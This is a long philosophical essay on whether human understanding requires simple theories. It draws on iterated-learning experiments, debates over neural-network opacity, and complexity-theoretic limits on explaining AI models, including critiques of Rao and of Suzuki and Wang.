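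In the other four chains, the experimenters secretly removed ambiguity. If a student used one label for several pictures, the next student saw that label with only one of those pictures. These languages ended with 12 to 23 labels, and the error still fell, by 0.43 on average. One language developed labels in three parts, for colour, shape and movement, with a single exception. Anyone who learns the nine parts and their order can label nearly every picture, including ones they have never seen.

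The experiment used only four chains. In *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task* (2017), Beckner, Pierrehumbert and Hay reanalysed its results and found that structure first rose and then seemed to fall, which they attributed to chance in a small sample. They ran 24 chains online. In *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (2018), Smith counts their study as a better-powered replication of the finding that structure develops gradually.

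The experiments support one of Queloz and Beckmann's claims, that repeated teaching can simplify something without anyone intending it. But where nothing forced the labels to stay informative, the chains produced languages that were simple and nearly useless. A theory passed from teachers to students could likewise become too simple to be useful unless people keep testing it against the world. However, the experiments involved labels rather than explanations, and nobody in them was trying to understand how anything works.

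### Whether teaching adds anything to memory

*Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) provides some evidence that the students' forgetting is not the only reason these chains simplify language. As Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) describe it in *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, some pairs used an artificial language to communicate and then passed it on to new pairs, while other pairs kept using theirs with no newcomers. Only the languages passed to new people developed reusable parts. The pairs that stayed together used a separate, unrelated label for each item. Since everyone had an ordinary human memory, the difference came from passing the language to newcomers.

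Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013), in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, had found the same pattern in a computer simulation. Their simulated speakers preferred simple languages and remembered only their last 80 observations, yet a pair that stayed together kept its unstructured language. The memory limit was not severe, though, because the language had only four meanings, which allowed about 20 observations for each. Smith reports that in a later model, structure could appear without new learners if speakers were influenced only by their last few exchanges.

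Raviv and colleagues then showed that groups of people can develop structured labels without new learners joining. They put 24 adults into six groups of four, who swapped partners over seven rounds of a guessing game while the number of scenes they had to describe grew from eight to 23. The labels became more systematic as the game went on. When the researchers added 18 more groups to the analysis, they found that having several partners was the main cause. Their explanation is that a separate label for everything is too hard to remember when each partner has their own variations.

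Memory and social life therefore work together in these studies, where new learners and extra partners simplify a language because each person can take in only so much. *Imperfect language learning reduces morphological overspecification* describes a design that separates the two more clearly, with 45 chains of ten learners. Every chain passed the language down in the same way, but in some chains certain learners had less time with it. As the title indicates, poorer learning removed grammatical detail that was unnecessary for conveying the message.

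Teaching limits the complexity of a theory more tightly than an expert's own memory does, because students have limited time and memory. An expert may have spent thirty years building her model, but her students have a term to learn it. If theories have to be taught as well as remembered, they should be closer in complexity to what fits in a course than to what a lifetime of study allows.

An experiment could test this more directly. Volunteers would spend several weeks learning to predict a complicated simulated system, with notes and a computer to reduce the load on memory. Half would be paid only for accuracy, and the other half would also have to teach a beginner in ten minutes. The researchers would then infer how complicated each volunteer's model was from their predictions, not from what they said. If the volunteers who had to teach used simpler models, that would be good evidence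 that social demands shape understanding itself. If only their explanations were simpler, Queloz and Beckmann would have explained why people describe what they understand in simple terms, but not why their understanding is simple.

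## The view that complexity is no bar to understanding

If people value simple accounts because they are easy to remember, demonstrate and teach, they may not need simplicity when they have other help. Several philosophers hold that a model's size does not determine how much people can understand with it. Some of them see a complicated model as a tool that may still give a scientist a short explanation. Others think the explanation itself can be as long as it needs to be.

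### A simple model without evidence

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, starts with an easy-to-follow model. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know why racial segregation is so common. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent two groups of people, and left some squares empty to represent vacant houses. A coin stays if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square. Everyone in the model would accept being in a minority, yet after enough moves the two groups end up in separate areas.

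The model gives what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. It shows how segregation could arise from personal preferences alone, but not that any real city became segregated this way. If institutions had kept the groups apart everywhere, Schelling's rule would explain no actual case, however clear it was. About twenty years later, W. A. V. Clark tested the idea and found limited evidence that preferences do contribute to real segregation. This evidence connected the model to actual cities without anyone having to simplify it. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that this, rather than opacity, is the main limit on understanding.

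### Details that can stay hidden

She then argues that people can ignore much of how a model works. A program can compute 7! (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by keeping a running product, or by first working out 6!, which requires 5!, and so on down to 1. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials doesn't need to know which method the program follows, and someone studying segregation doesn't need to know the path of any one coin.

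Sullivan accepts that someone would learn nothing about segregation from a box if she knew only that it turns boards with scattered dots into boards with clustered dots, and didn't know the rule about neighbours. But Sullivan thinks people know more than this about deep neural networks, which have many layers of simple calculating units between input and output. Their builders choose the layers, the data and the training method, and test the result on new cases. They can also use tools that highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer. They don't know what each weight (a number that training adjusts) contributes, but Sullivan thinks this need not stop them from understanding what the network models.

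### Three networks

Sullivan compares three networks that she takes to be equally opaque. In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues reported that the first could tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs better than dermatologists. Because doctors already knew a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, they can use the network to understand why one mole needs a biopsy and another does not, and they can investigate any new visual pattern it reveals. The training images showed mainly white skin, so this understanding does not extend to other skin tones.

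Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained a network called Deep Patient on the hospital records of more than 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical conditions. It was 15% more accurate than earlier methods, but one of the researchers, Joel Dudley, said "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Deep Patient did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. The researchers guessed that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is little evidence that a patient is ill. This suggests that the network partly relied on doctors' decisions to order tests, which may be signs of a disease but do not cause it.

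Wang and Kosinski's 2018 network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it identified which was which with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also relied on grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones, and other research counted against the theory. The network's success therefore does not give us an understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

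The comparison shows that evidence for the link matters a great deal. It cannot show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are equally opaque. To show that, Sullivan would need two models backed by the same evidence, one readable and one opaque, that gave people the same understanding. It is also hard to tell how much the melanoma network adds, since dermatologists already had most of the understanding. The same question arises in cosmology. Doboszewski and Elder report in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) that the philosopher Helen Meskhidze argues that networks do help cosmologists understand the universe, partly because cosmologists use them alongside simulations that already include the relevant physics.

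Wilkenfeld could accept most of this. He defines understanding by what a person has in her head, and a doctor may learn something as short as "moles with this kind of border are often cancerous" from the melanoma network. Sullivan's argument is about whether the tool has to be simple, and it leaves open whether the understanding people get from it has to be.

### Whether anyone can skip the model

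Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reject the comparison with factorials. A programmer who leaves factorials to a subroutine still knows exactly what it computes, because the definition fits on one line. Nobody has such a definition for a network that recognises handwritten digits. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them. So the rule itself stays hidden, as well as the way the network carries it out. Schelling, by contrast, chose his rule and could reason about it.

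Räz and Beisbart also point to a gap in the theory of deep learning. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks learned the wrong labels, which they could do only by memorising them. Yet when the labels are correct, the same kinds of networks do well on new images, and theorists can only partly explain why. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) says that researchers still do not understand the dynamics of training, and traces this partly to properties that networks share with complex systems in nature. Räz and Beisbart conclude that a network may succeed by using features that happen to correlate with the right answer but do not explain it.

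In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan responds to two other critics, but her argument also suggests an answer to Räz and Beisbart. She sees a model as a means of understanding something else. It suggests an explanation, which researchers then have to support with outside evidence. They may need to know some things about the model to do this, but what they need to know depends on what they want to understand.

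One of her examples is a network that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It was very accurate, and it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, but only because of how hospitals already treated them. A doctor who used the network to decide whom to treat could have sent home the people who most needed care.

Sullivan counts this as a failure of the link, while Räz and Beisbart would say that nobody understood what the network was doing. How researchers could find the mistake matters more than what we call it. They could give the network two records that differ only in asthma, see that it predicts a lower risk for the patient with asthma, and ask a hospital why. They could do this without reading the weights, which favours Sullivan, but somebody would have to think of testing asthma. If the model were a short list of rules, a doctor would notice the odd rule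 without looking for it. Opacity therefore makes it harder to find out whether the link is sound, even if it does no harm once researchers have shown that it is.

Doboszewski and Elder also defend outside checks, arguing that astronomers can rely on opaque methods to make images of black holes as long as other methods independently check the results. But this claim is about reliability, and a reliable tool, such as a barometer, may not help anyone understand the storms it predicts.

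Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, argues that even strong evidence linking a model to the phenomenon it predicts is not enough for understanding. In 2021 Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained networks to forecast the weather with almost no meteorology built in, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Later networks have done better than conventional models. A meteorologist who uses such a network may have excellent evidence that it tracks the weather. But if it predicts a thunderstorm, she still cannot say why the storm will come, because she does not know whether the network's calculations correspond to any law, cause or mechanism.

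A conventional simulation also has far too many steps for the meteorologist to follow, but she knows which laws its forecasts rest on because its builders put in the equations of fluid motion. This supports part of Sullivan's view, because it means a huge number of steps does not by itself prevent understanding. With the network, she lacks a description in terms of air and heat instead of weights. But knowing the equations is not always enough. Doboszewski and Elder argue that simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, are still opaque, in the sense that modellers do not fully understand why the simulations succeed or fail.

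### Explanations of any length

In 2021 Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher defended the bolder thesis that no amount of complexity makes a thing unexplainable. In Carl Hempel's account of explanation, one of several they use, we explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. For example, the law that all metals expand when heated explains why a hot copper rod got longer. We could replace this law with a separate one for each metal, plus a statement that there are no other metals. The explanation would be much longer, but the conclusion would follow just as strictly.

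Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a network that sorts images. Its answer follows from the numbers that make up the image, the network's weights and connections, and the rule that it gives the most probable label. Reading out a hundred million weights at one a second would take more than three years, but they say that the list explains the answer however long the list is.

Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that the thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the answer, known or unknown, and false if it claims that people can always write down a true account of what produced the answer. One of his reasons is that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would predict equally well. Another is that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas the weights are particular facts about one network.

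Neither reason is convincing when people can open the network's file. Many settings of the weights might fit the training data equally well, but the file shows which one this network has. The weights can also count as particular facts, like the sizes of the gears in a clock, rather than as laws. The rules of arithmetic then serve as the laws.

The thesis holds for explanations, but not for what people understand. Erasmus and colleagues allow that a longer explanation may be harder to understand. Páez has a better argument on this point. In a network, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others, so a person who could see every weight would still struggle to say what difference any feature of the image made. She would be in much the same position as Wilkenfeld's fellow student with his memorised proof. The weights also explain only why the network classified a mole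 as cancerous, not why the mole is cancerous.

### Seeing what follows without calculating

Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" for AI systems and ask whether people can use what they know about these systems. He draws on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, is consistent, and fits the data. A theory is intelligible to a scientist if she can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. For example, anyone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed jar will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the sides harder and more often.

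Whether a theory passes this test depends on the period and the field. In the seventeenth century, scientists generally thought that a theory of motion was intelligible only if bodies acted on one another by contact. In the eighteenth, after Newton's success, they treated gravity acting at a distance as a model of intelligibility.

Length is not part of the test, which works better than counting bits for the logic with one connective. Nicod's axiom, though short, fails the test because hardly anyone can see what follows from it.

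For large models, though, simplicity still matters under this test. Beisbart points out that even if a scientist knew what explanation a network contained, it would probably have too many parameters for her to draw conclusions from it. A forecaster who has run a weather network thousands of times may still come to sense which conditions lead it to predict a storm. Beisbart grants that she then has some understanding of the weather, but not of why a particular storm occurs, because she is not reasoning from an explanation. What she has learned is also presumably much smaller than the network.

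Simplicity still matters here because human minds are limited, but it is not part of what understanding is. A being that could work with a hundred million weights as easily as we picture molecules in a jar would pass de Regt's test without a simple theory.

### Understanding as skill

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, describes a kind of understanding that does not require a theory. A person has pragmatic understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it successfully for her purposes, even when conditions vary, and deserves credit for gaining those skills. A radiologist's skill at spotting tumours in X-rays counts, even if she cannot describe her method, because she learned it through practice and controls how she uses it. Good eyesight does not count, because people do nothing to acquire it.

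The requirement of credit is odd if, as Queloz and Beckmann think, the point of the concept of understanding is to tell people whom to rely on. Airline passengers don't care whether a good pilot practised for years or found it easy. But Stuart uses the requirement to argue that present AI systems cannot have pragmatic understanding, because they cannot be responsible for their abilities.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets a different standard, which deep networks often meet. A system understands a property of a thing if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing, and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn still calls the networks' understanding "fractured", partly because it is only weakly unifying. He does not require unity for understanding, but he counts it as part of the scientific ideal, much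 as Friedman did.

Stuart's definition sets no limit on how complicated the system can be. A biologist can become skilled at using AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, without following its calculations. Stuart thinks such a biologist understands the program in his sense, and also understands proteins if the program makes her better at working with them. This is a reasonable account of skill, but it leaves out much of what people want from science. The biologist may know which predictions to trust and how to use them, yet be unable to say why a protein folds as it does.

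### Groups and tutors

Stuart extends his account to laboratories. He says any laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, because its people and instruments together have the necessary skills and abilities, and some of the people deserve credit for their skills. He leaves open whether this understanding belongs to the people and instruments together or to the laboratory as a separate thing, like a company that a court can convict.

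A group can plausibly understand something too large for any one of its members. Suppose one engineer knows an airliner's engines, another its wings and a third its control software. None of them alone can say how heavier engines would affect the landing, but they can work it out together. As a group they can explain the aircraft and handle new cases, which is what understanding a subject requires. Their whole account of the aircraft can be very long, but they have to keep what they tell one another short. The engine specialist, for example, might give the others only the engines' new weight and position. Sullivan describes a similar arrangement in software, where engineers divide a program into modules so that nobody needs to know the inner workings of every module.

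It is less clear who understands when one of the partners is a computer. Beisbart considers a scientist who runs a network on altered inputs to see what would happen in each case. The philosopher Paul Teller had similarly suggested that people could survey computer-aided proofs with the computer's help. Beisbart replies that only the scientist and the computer together would have the understanding, and that people usually want to know what a person understands without such help. Ruling out such help seems too strict as a general rule, since few people would say a mathematician doesn't understand a proof because she needs paper to work through it. Beisbart's other reply, that the network may not contain an explanation for either of them to use, is more convincing.

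An AI tutor could help more than a network that only predicts, because a person can ask it for reasons. Suppose a student spends a year questioning one about the chemistry of a cell. Having its answers available is not enough for understanding, just as, in Stuart's comparison, standing in an archive is not the same as understanding history. Alison Hills's account, which Beisbart summarises, suggests testing whether the student can put an explanation in her own words and work out what would follow if the facts were slightly different. If she can do this for the part she has just studied, she understands that part. She also needs some way to check the tutor's explanations against experiments, since they, like Schelling's model, could be clear without being true of the world.

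By the end of the year, she may have understood every part at some point and forgotten most of the details. Whether she understands the cell depends partly on how its parts are connected. If they affect one another in only a few ways, she can remember a rough map of the whole and ask the tutor for details when she needs them. If the effect of each part depends on the state of all the others, she can't combine what she learned about single parts, and she will have to ask the tutor about every new case, relying on its predictions much as the meteorologist relies on her network.

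## The view that some systems have no short explanation

Some researchers think many of the systems people most want to understand cannot be explained, even roughly, in a way a student could keep in her head. If they are right, a better tutor would not help her, because any short account of these systems would leave out most of what matters.

### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, set out this view by comparing two board games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, never loses. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, despite a long history of instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording call the rules of Go "heavy tailed" because, whichever few a player learns, she still has a great deal to gain from the rest.

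They attribute this partly to the number of plausible games of Go. They roughly estimate that there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so many that knowledge that rules out half of them is nearly useless. But a game can have that many possibilities and still have a short account. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from one of the heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Even a single heap of a million objects allows far more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, yet one rule is enough for perfect play: write the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and move so that every column has an even number of 1s. Go is hard to summarise because nobody has found a pattern like that in it.

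Lillicrap and Kording think trained neural networks are more like Go than tic-tac-toe. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, but training spreads its knowledge over millions of weights. Engineers had shrunk such networks, but in 2019 they could not readily get below about 100,000 weights for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and people could not make sense of the smaller networks either.

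On this view, some systems have no short explanation because the world is full of particulars. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and in one famous song they are red. Hardly any of these facts follow from other facts, so people have to store them individually. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and seem to know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A network that performs as well as people do has to hold much the same information, so it cannot be made shorter if that information cannot be compressed.

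This works better for balloons than for Go. A short program can play Go perfectly by trying every continuation to the end of the game and choosing a move that leads to the best result, although no real computer could finish the calculation. Perfect Go therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity and is complicated only for players with limited time.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, raise the same problem about AlphaZero, a program that learned board games only by playing against itself. The rules of the games and the training method are both short, so the finished network contains almost no information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. They think this measure misses what the network learned, and they propose another, epiplexity, that takes computing time into account. It is the length of the model, L(M), in the shortest two-part description of the data that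 someone can use within a fixed amount of computation.

Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules determine whether each square on a grid is on or off at the next step. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules to predict the grid, but one who cannot run them for enough steps does better by learning which shapes tend to appear, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and what happens when they meet. That observer's model is longer than the rules, but she can use it to make predictions.

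People may need a long account of a system either because it contains many unrelated facts or because its short description takes too long to use. Only the first kind of system has no short description, but knowing that a short description of Go exists hardly helps a person understand the game.

### Whether knowing the recipe is enough

Lillicrap and Kording suggest studying the recipe that produces a network, which consists of the architecture (how its units connect), the objective that training tries to achieve, the learning rule that adjusts the weights, and the data. Everything except the data fits into a few equations that students can learn. But someone could hear every image and label in the data read aloud without grasping the whole. Lillicrap and Kording recommend the same approach to neuroscientists, who would ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. They point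 out that human DNA holds at most about six billion bits, much of it redundant, so the inherited part of the recipe may be short enough to understand.

A person who knows the recipe can answer some questions about the product. One example is the network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Anyone who knew that its training rewarded agreement with hospital records, and that hospitals already treated these patients differently, could have predicted the mistake without looking at the network's weights. An engineer who knows the recipe can also predict how some changes to it will affect the next network.

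The same recipe, however, can produce a network that recognises new images or, if someone shuffles the training labels, one that has only memorised the training images. The recipe alone therefore cannot explain why the two networks behave differently. Lillicrap and Kording accept that they cannot say how a network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights. They recommend the recipe because they think it is the best understanding available "for the moment", and they allow that somebody may find a compact language for describing trained networks.

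AlphaZero shows the gap most clearly, because it was trained without outside data. In principle, the code, the rules of the game and the random seed determine every weight. An engineer who has these few pages has an almost complete description of the network, far shorter than the file that stores it. If understanding were simply having a short description from which everything else follows, she would understand AlphaZero's play as well as anyone could. But she couldn't say why it gave up a corner of the board without further study. Wilkenfeld can explain this, because the computer, rather than the engineer, works out what follows from the description. Chaitin would find it harder to explain, because he ignores how long a program takes to run.

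### A temperature for networks

Many neuroscientists hope for a level of description between single cells and the recipe, like the one physics has for gases. Nobody could list the state of every molecule in a gas, but people can predict and control what the gas will do using a few quantities such as temperature and pressure.

Lillicrap and Kording give two reasons for doubting that this will work for brains. First, each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth, so averaging over cells could lose most of what the brain has learned. Averaging over the molecules of a gas loses little because they are interchangeable and have short memories. Second, a model that could do what the brain does would have to contain what the brain knows about the world, so it can't be brief unless that knowledge can be stated briefly.

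The second argument is right about a model that does everything the brain does, but people rarely ask that much of an explanation. Temperature, for example, leaves out the position of each molecule. Lillicrap and Kording grant that a simplified model of how people move their eyes could be useful. A librarian can explain how the catalogue works without reciting the titles, and someone might similarly give a short account of how a network stores and looks up facts without listing them. Only experiments inside networks can settle whether their methods are separate enough from their contents for this to work.

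### Counting explanations

Lillicrap and Kording use examples to argue that some systems have no short explanation. Grünwald's counting argument about random strings proves a stronger claim. The vast majority of strings have no short description, and any system's answers can be written out as a string, so the vast majority of possible systems have no short explanation.

A system that takes ten inputs, each 0 or 1, can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of inputs. If it answers yes or no to each combination, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible systems. There are fewer than 2²⁰¹ explanations of up to 200 bits (about 25 typed characters), and each can completely describe only one system, so fewer than one system in 10²⁴⁷ has an explanation that short. As with strings, hardly any system has a complete explanation much shorter than the full table of its answers.

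*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) shows that for random systems, a rough explanation is not much easier to find than an exact one. A fixed explanation and a randomly chosen system agree on average on half of the 1,024 inputs, and the chance that they agree on at least three quarters is below one in 2¹⁸⁴. There are fewer than 2¹⁷¹ explanations of up to 170 bits, so fewer than one system in 8,000 has an explanation of that length that is right on at least three quarters of the inputs.

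Rao makes the much stronger claim that, for nearly every system, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false, because someone could copy 614 of the 1,024 answers and record only the more common answer for the other 410. That explanation takes 615 bits plus a short instruction for reading it, and it is wrong on at most 205 inputs, or a fifth. Rao's proof adds up the chances that each explanation of a given length is wrong on less than a quarter of the inputs, and the total stays small only for explanations of up to about 18% of the table's length. Random systems do lack short explanations that are approximately right, but accuracy improves well before the explanation is as long as the table.

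### A simpler model must differ somewhere

Rao's main result, the complexity gap theorem, applies to every model, random or not. If an explanation has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model it explains, by more than a small constant, the two give different answers on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, a program for the explanation would also be a program for the model. The model's shortest program would then be no longer than the explanation's, which contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler.

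The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that a shorter explanation will disagree with the model on at least one input. A model might take 1,000-bit inputs and answer "no" to all of them except one, which its builders picked by tossing coins. A full description of the model has to identify that input, which takes about 1,000 bits. The explanation that it always answers "no" is nearly 1,000 bits shorter, yet it is wrong on only one input in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which nobody testing the model would ever come across.

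Rao also argues that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero. This is true if the average covers every possible input, but the proof fails if only some inputs are tested. Rao replaces the model with another that gives the same answers on the tested inputs and simple answers elsewhere. He claims that this replacement, plus corrections for the untested inputs, would describe the original model in fewer bits than its shortest description, which is impossible. But the corrections may be long enough to remove the contradiction.

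The system with ten inputs provides a counterexample. Suppose it answers "no" whenever the first input is 0, and gives answers chosen by coin tosses whenever the first input is 1. Its full description takes about 512 bits. But if people only ever use it with the first input set to 0, "it always says no" is a perfect explanation for them. The proof therefore fails, because a system that is far too complicated to explain in full may be simple in the cases people meet.

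The same weakness affects Rao's conclusion for regulators that no set of rules can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow, and negligible error at once. This conclusion follows if a single wrong answer anywhere counts as more than negligible error. The theorem does not rule out having all three by the more usual standard of how often an explanation is wrong in practice.

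### Surprise plus explanation

Rao compares a model only with its explanation. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also consider how complicated the world is and how well the model predicts it. Their theorem concerns an input x, such as a question, and the true output y, such as the right answer. The model gives y a probability Q(y|x), and the surprise at y is log₂(1/Q(y|x)) bits, which is small when that probability is high.

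An explanation e is completely faithful, in their sense, if a fixed program can calculate from it the probability of every output the model might give, as precisely as anyone likes. This is faithfulness to what the model does, and it need not include how the model does it. Finally, C(y|x) is the conditional complexity of the output, the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. If |e| is the length of the explanation in bits, then

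log₂(1/Q(y|x)) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The constant c does not depend on the model, the input or the output. If we ignore c and the logarithm of |e|, the inequality means that surprise plus explanation length is at least the complexity of the output.

The proof uses Shannon's link between prediction and compression. Anyone who has the explanation can work out the model's probabilities and use them to encode y in about log₂(1/Q(y|x)) bits. The explanation followed by the encoded output is therefore a program that produces y from x, so the shortest such program is no longer than this one. The term 2 log₂(|e| + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

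Averaged over the questions and answers that a model meets, the inequality implies that four conditions cannot hold together:

- The true outputs are complex, even for someone who has the inputs.
- The model predicts them well.
- The model has a completely faithful explanation for every input.
- These explanations are short.

Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma. Nobody can make the world simpler, and people want both good models and readable explanations. Suzuki and Wang therefore conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the task.

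### How far the theorem reaches

Suppose the right answer to a question is a 10,000-bit text that no shorter program could produce from the question, and the model's surprisal for that text is only 100 bits. A completely faithful explanation of how the model handles the question then needs 9,900 bits, give or take the constant.

A 9,900-bit explanation is short compared with the model. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with seven billion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. A person reading English day and night would get through about four billion bits a year, so she would need 14 years to read the weights. At the same speed, she could read the explanation in about 80 seconds. A text with no redundancy would be much harder to follow than ordinary English, but the theorem does not show that she couldn't understand it. The theorem also can never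 require an explanation much longer than the output, because a program can always contain the output and print it.

When the answer is yes or no, the theorem gives no useful lower limit on the length of the explanation. Consider a network that classifies a photograph of a mole as "cancerous" or "harmless". One short program prints the first word and another prints the second, so the conditional complexity of the right answer is never more than a small constant, whatever the photograph shows. The right-hand side of the inequality is then at most a constant, even if the network has a billion weights. Many of the systems for which people most want explanations, such as those that help to decide on loans, bail or treatment, give answers of this kind.

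The theorem regains some force if we treat many answers as one output. For the system with ten inputs, we can treat the list of all 1,024 combinations as a single input and the list of all 1,024 answers as a single output. If the right answers are random, their complexity is about 1,024 bits, and a model that gets them all right with near certainty needs an explanation almost that long. This result agrees with the counting argument. But it applies to an explanation of the whole model, and a patient who wants to know about one diagnosis may not need one.

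The theorem also shows little about outputs that are complex only because they are random. For example, the result of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best possible model gives every sequence the same probability, so its surprise is also 1,000 bits, and "the coin is fair" explains this model completely. Yet the model fails the condition on good prediction because its surprise is high.

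The quadrilemma therefore matters most when the outputs are complex but a good model can still predict them. Such a model must hold a lot of information that can't be derived from anything shorter, like the facts about balloons. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize, but do not prove, that language and images are like this. They note that computers could not generate text well before large language models.

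*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* supports them with a similar argument. Evolution took millions of years to solve problems such as vision, and engineers have worked on them for decades, so a trivial solution probably does not exist. When a very simple system seems to solve such a problem, it is probably relying on a superficial feature that will fail elsewhere. This is a good reason to distrust simple explanations of vision or language, but a short solution can still be hard to find. AlphaZero's recipe is short, yet researchers needed decades of work on game-playing programs to find it.

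### Settling for less than everything

Both theorems limit complete explanations, and Suzuki and Wang say that theirs does not cover approximate ones. One of their examples shows how much shorter an approximation can be. They start with a simple probability law for strings of symbols, then make one long, patternless string very slightly more likely and another string less likely by the same amount. An exact statement of the new law has to identify the patternless string, which may take thousands of bits, yet the old law predicts almost as well.

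Rao tries to calculate how long an approximate explanation has to be when a model's output changes only gradually as its inputs change. He divides the space of possible inputs into small boxes and states one output value for each box. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, and moving a distance of 1 changes the output by at most 1. To get within 0.1 of the right output, a model with two inputs needs 64 boxes, while a model with ten inputs needs about a trillion. Rao takes this as a reason why models with many inputs are hard to explain, but these numbers apply only to his method of description. For example, the output of a model that averages its ten inputs also changes gradually, and a one-line formula describes it exactly.

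The number of boxes falls if the inputs that occur in practice fill only part of the space. Most possible arrangements of coloured dots, for example, look nothing like a photograph. Rao shows that if data with 1,000 dimensions lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the number of boxes grows with the tenth power of the required precision instead of the thousandth. This greatly reduces the number of boxes but can still leave far more than anyone could read.

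A local explanation covers only inputs close to one particular case. In the example with gradual changes, the model's output for one case is within 0.1 of its output for every input at a distance of 0.1 or less, so a single number describes the model there. That number hardly explains anything, though, because it doesn't show which inputs matter or in which direction. Rao claims that explanations of larger neighbourhoods also stay short, but his proof relies on a program that looks up the value for the right box, and he doesn't count the bits needed to store all the values. He has therefore only shown that local explanations are short where the model barely changes.

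An explanation for a particular purpose can leave out much more. Rao suggests that anyone who asks for an explanation should specify which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable and what form the answer should take. For example, an inspector may want to know only whether a lending model gives different answers to applicants who differ only in postcode. The answer could be one sentence, even if a full description of the model would be extremely long. Neither theorem rules out such a short answer. But the inspector then understands only one thing about the model, and she had to know what to ask.

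### Whether trained networks are like random functions

The counting argument applies to functions chosen at random from all possible ones, and trained networks are very different from these. For example, a network that recognises handwritten digits gives an answer for each of about 10²³⁶ possible pictures. If a billion bits can store the network, they also completely describe those answers, whereas a random function with that many inputs would almost certainly need far more. Any function that fits on a computer but covers that many inputs is already one of the rare compressible ones, so the counting argument doesn't show whether it has an even shorter description.

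Experiments on small neural networks suggest that they are biased toward simple functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, which allow 128 input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity by looking for repeated patterns in its list of 128 outputs, much as a zip program would.

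The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so simple functions are a tiny fraction of the total. But the chance that a network with random weights computes any particular function roughly halves with each extra bit. The two effects nearly cancel, so these networks produce simple functions about as often as complicated ones.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 answers, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other 64. The ordinary networks did well when the function was simple. The researchers then weakened the preference for simplicity by starting training from more widely spread weights, and the networks did much worse on simple functions. All the learners did badly on very complicated ones.

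A preference for simplicity helps a network only if the task has some pattern, so a network that does well on new cases has probably found one. Its success is therefore evidence against treating it as a random table. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets are highly compressible, and that even GPT language models with random weights are more likely to generate sequences that short formulas can produce.

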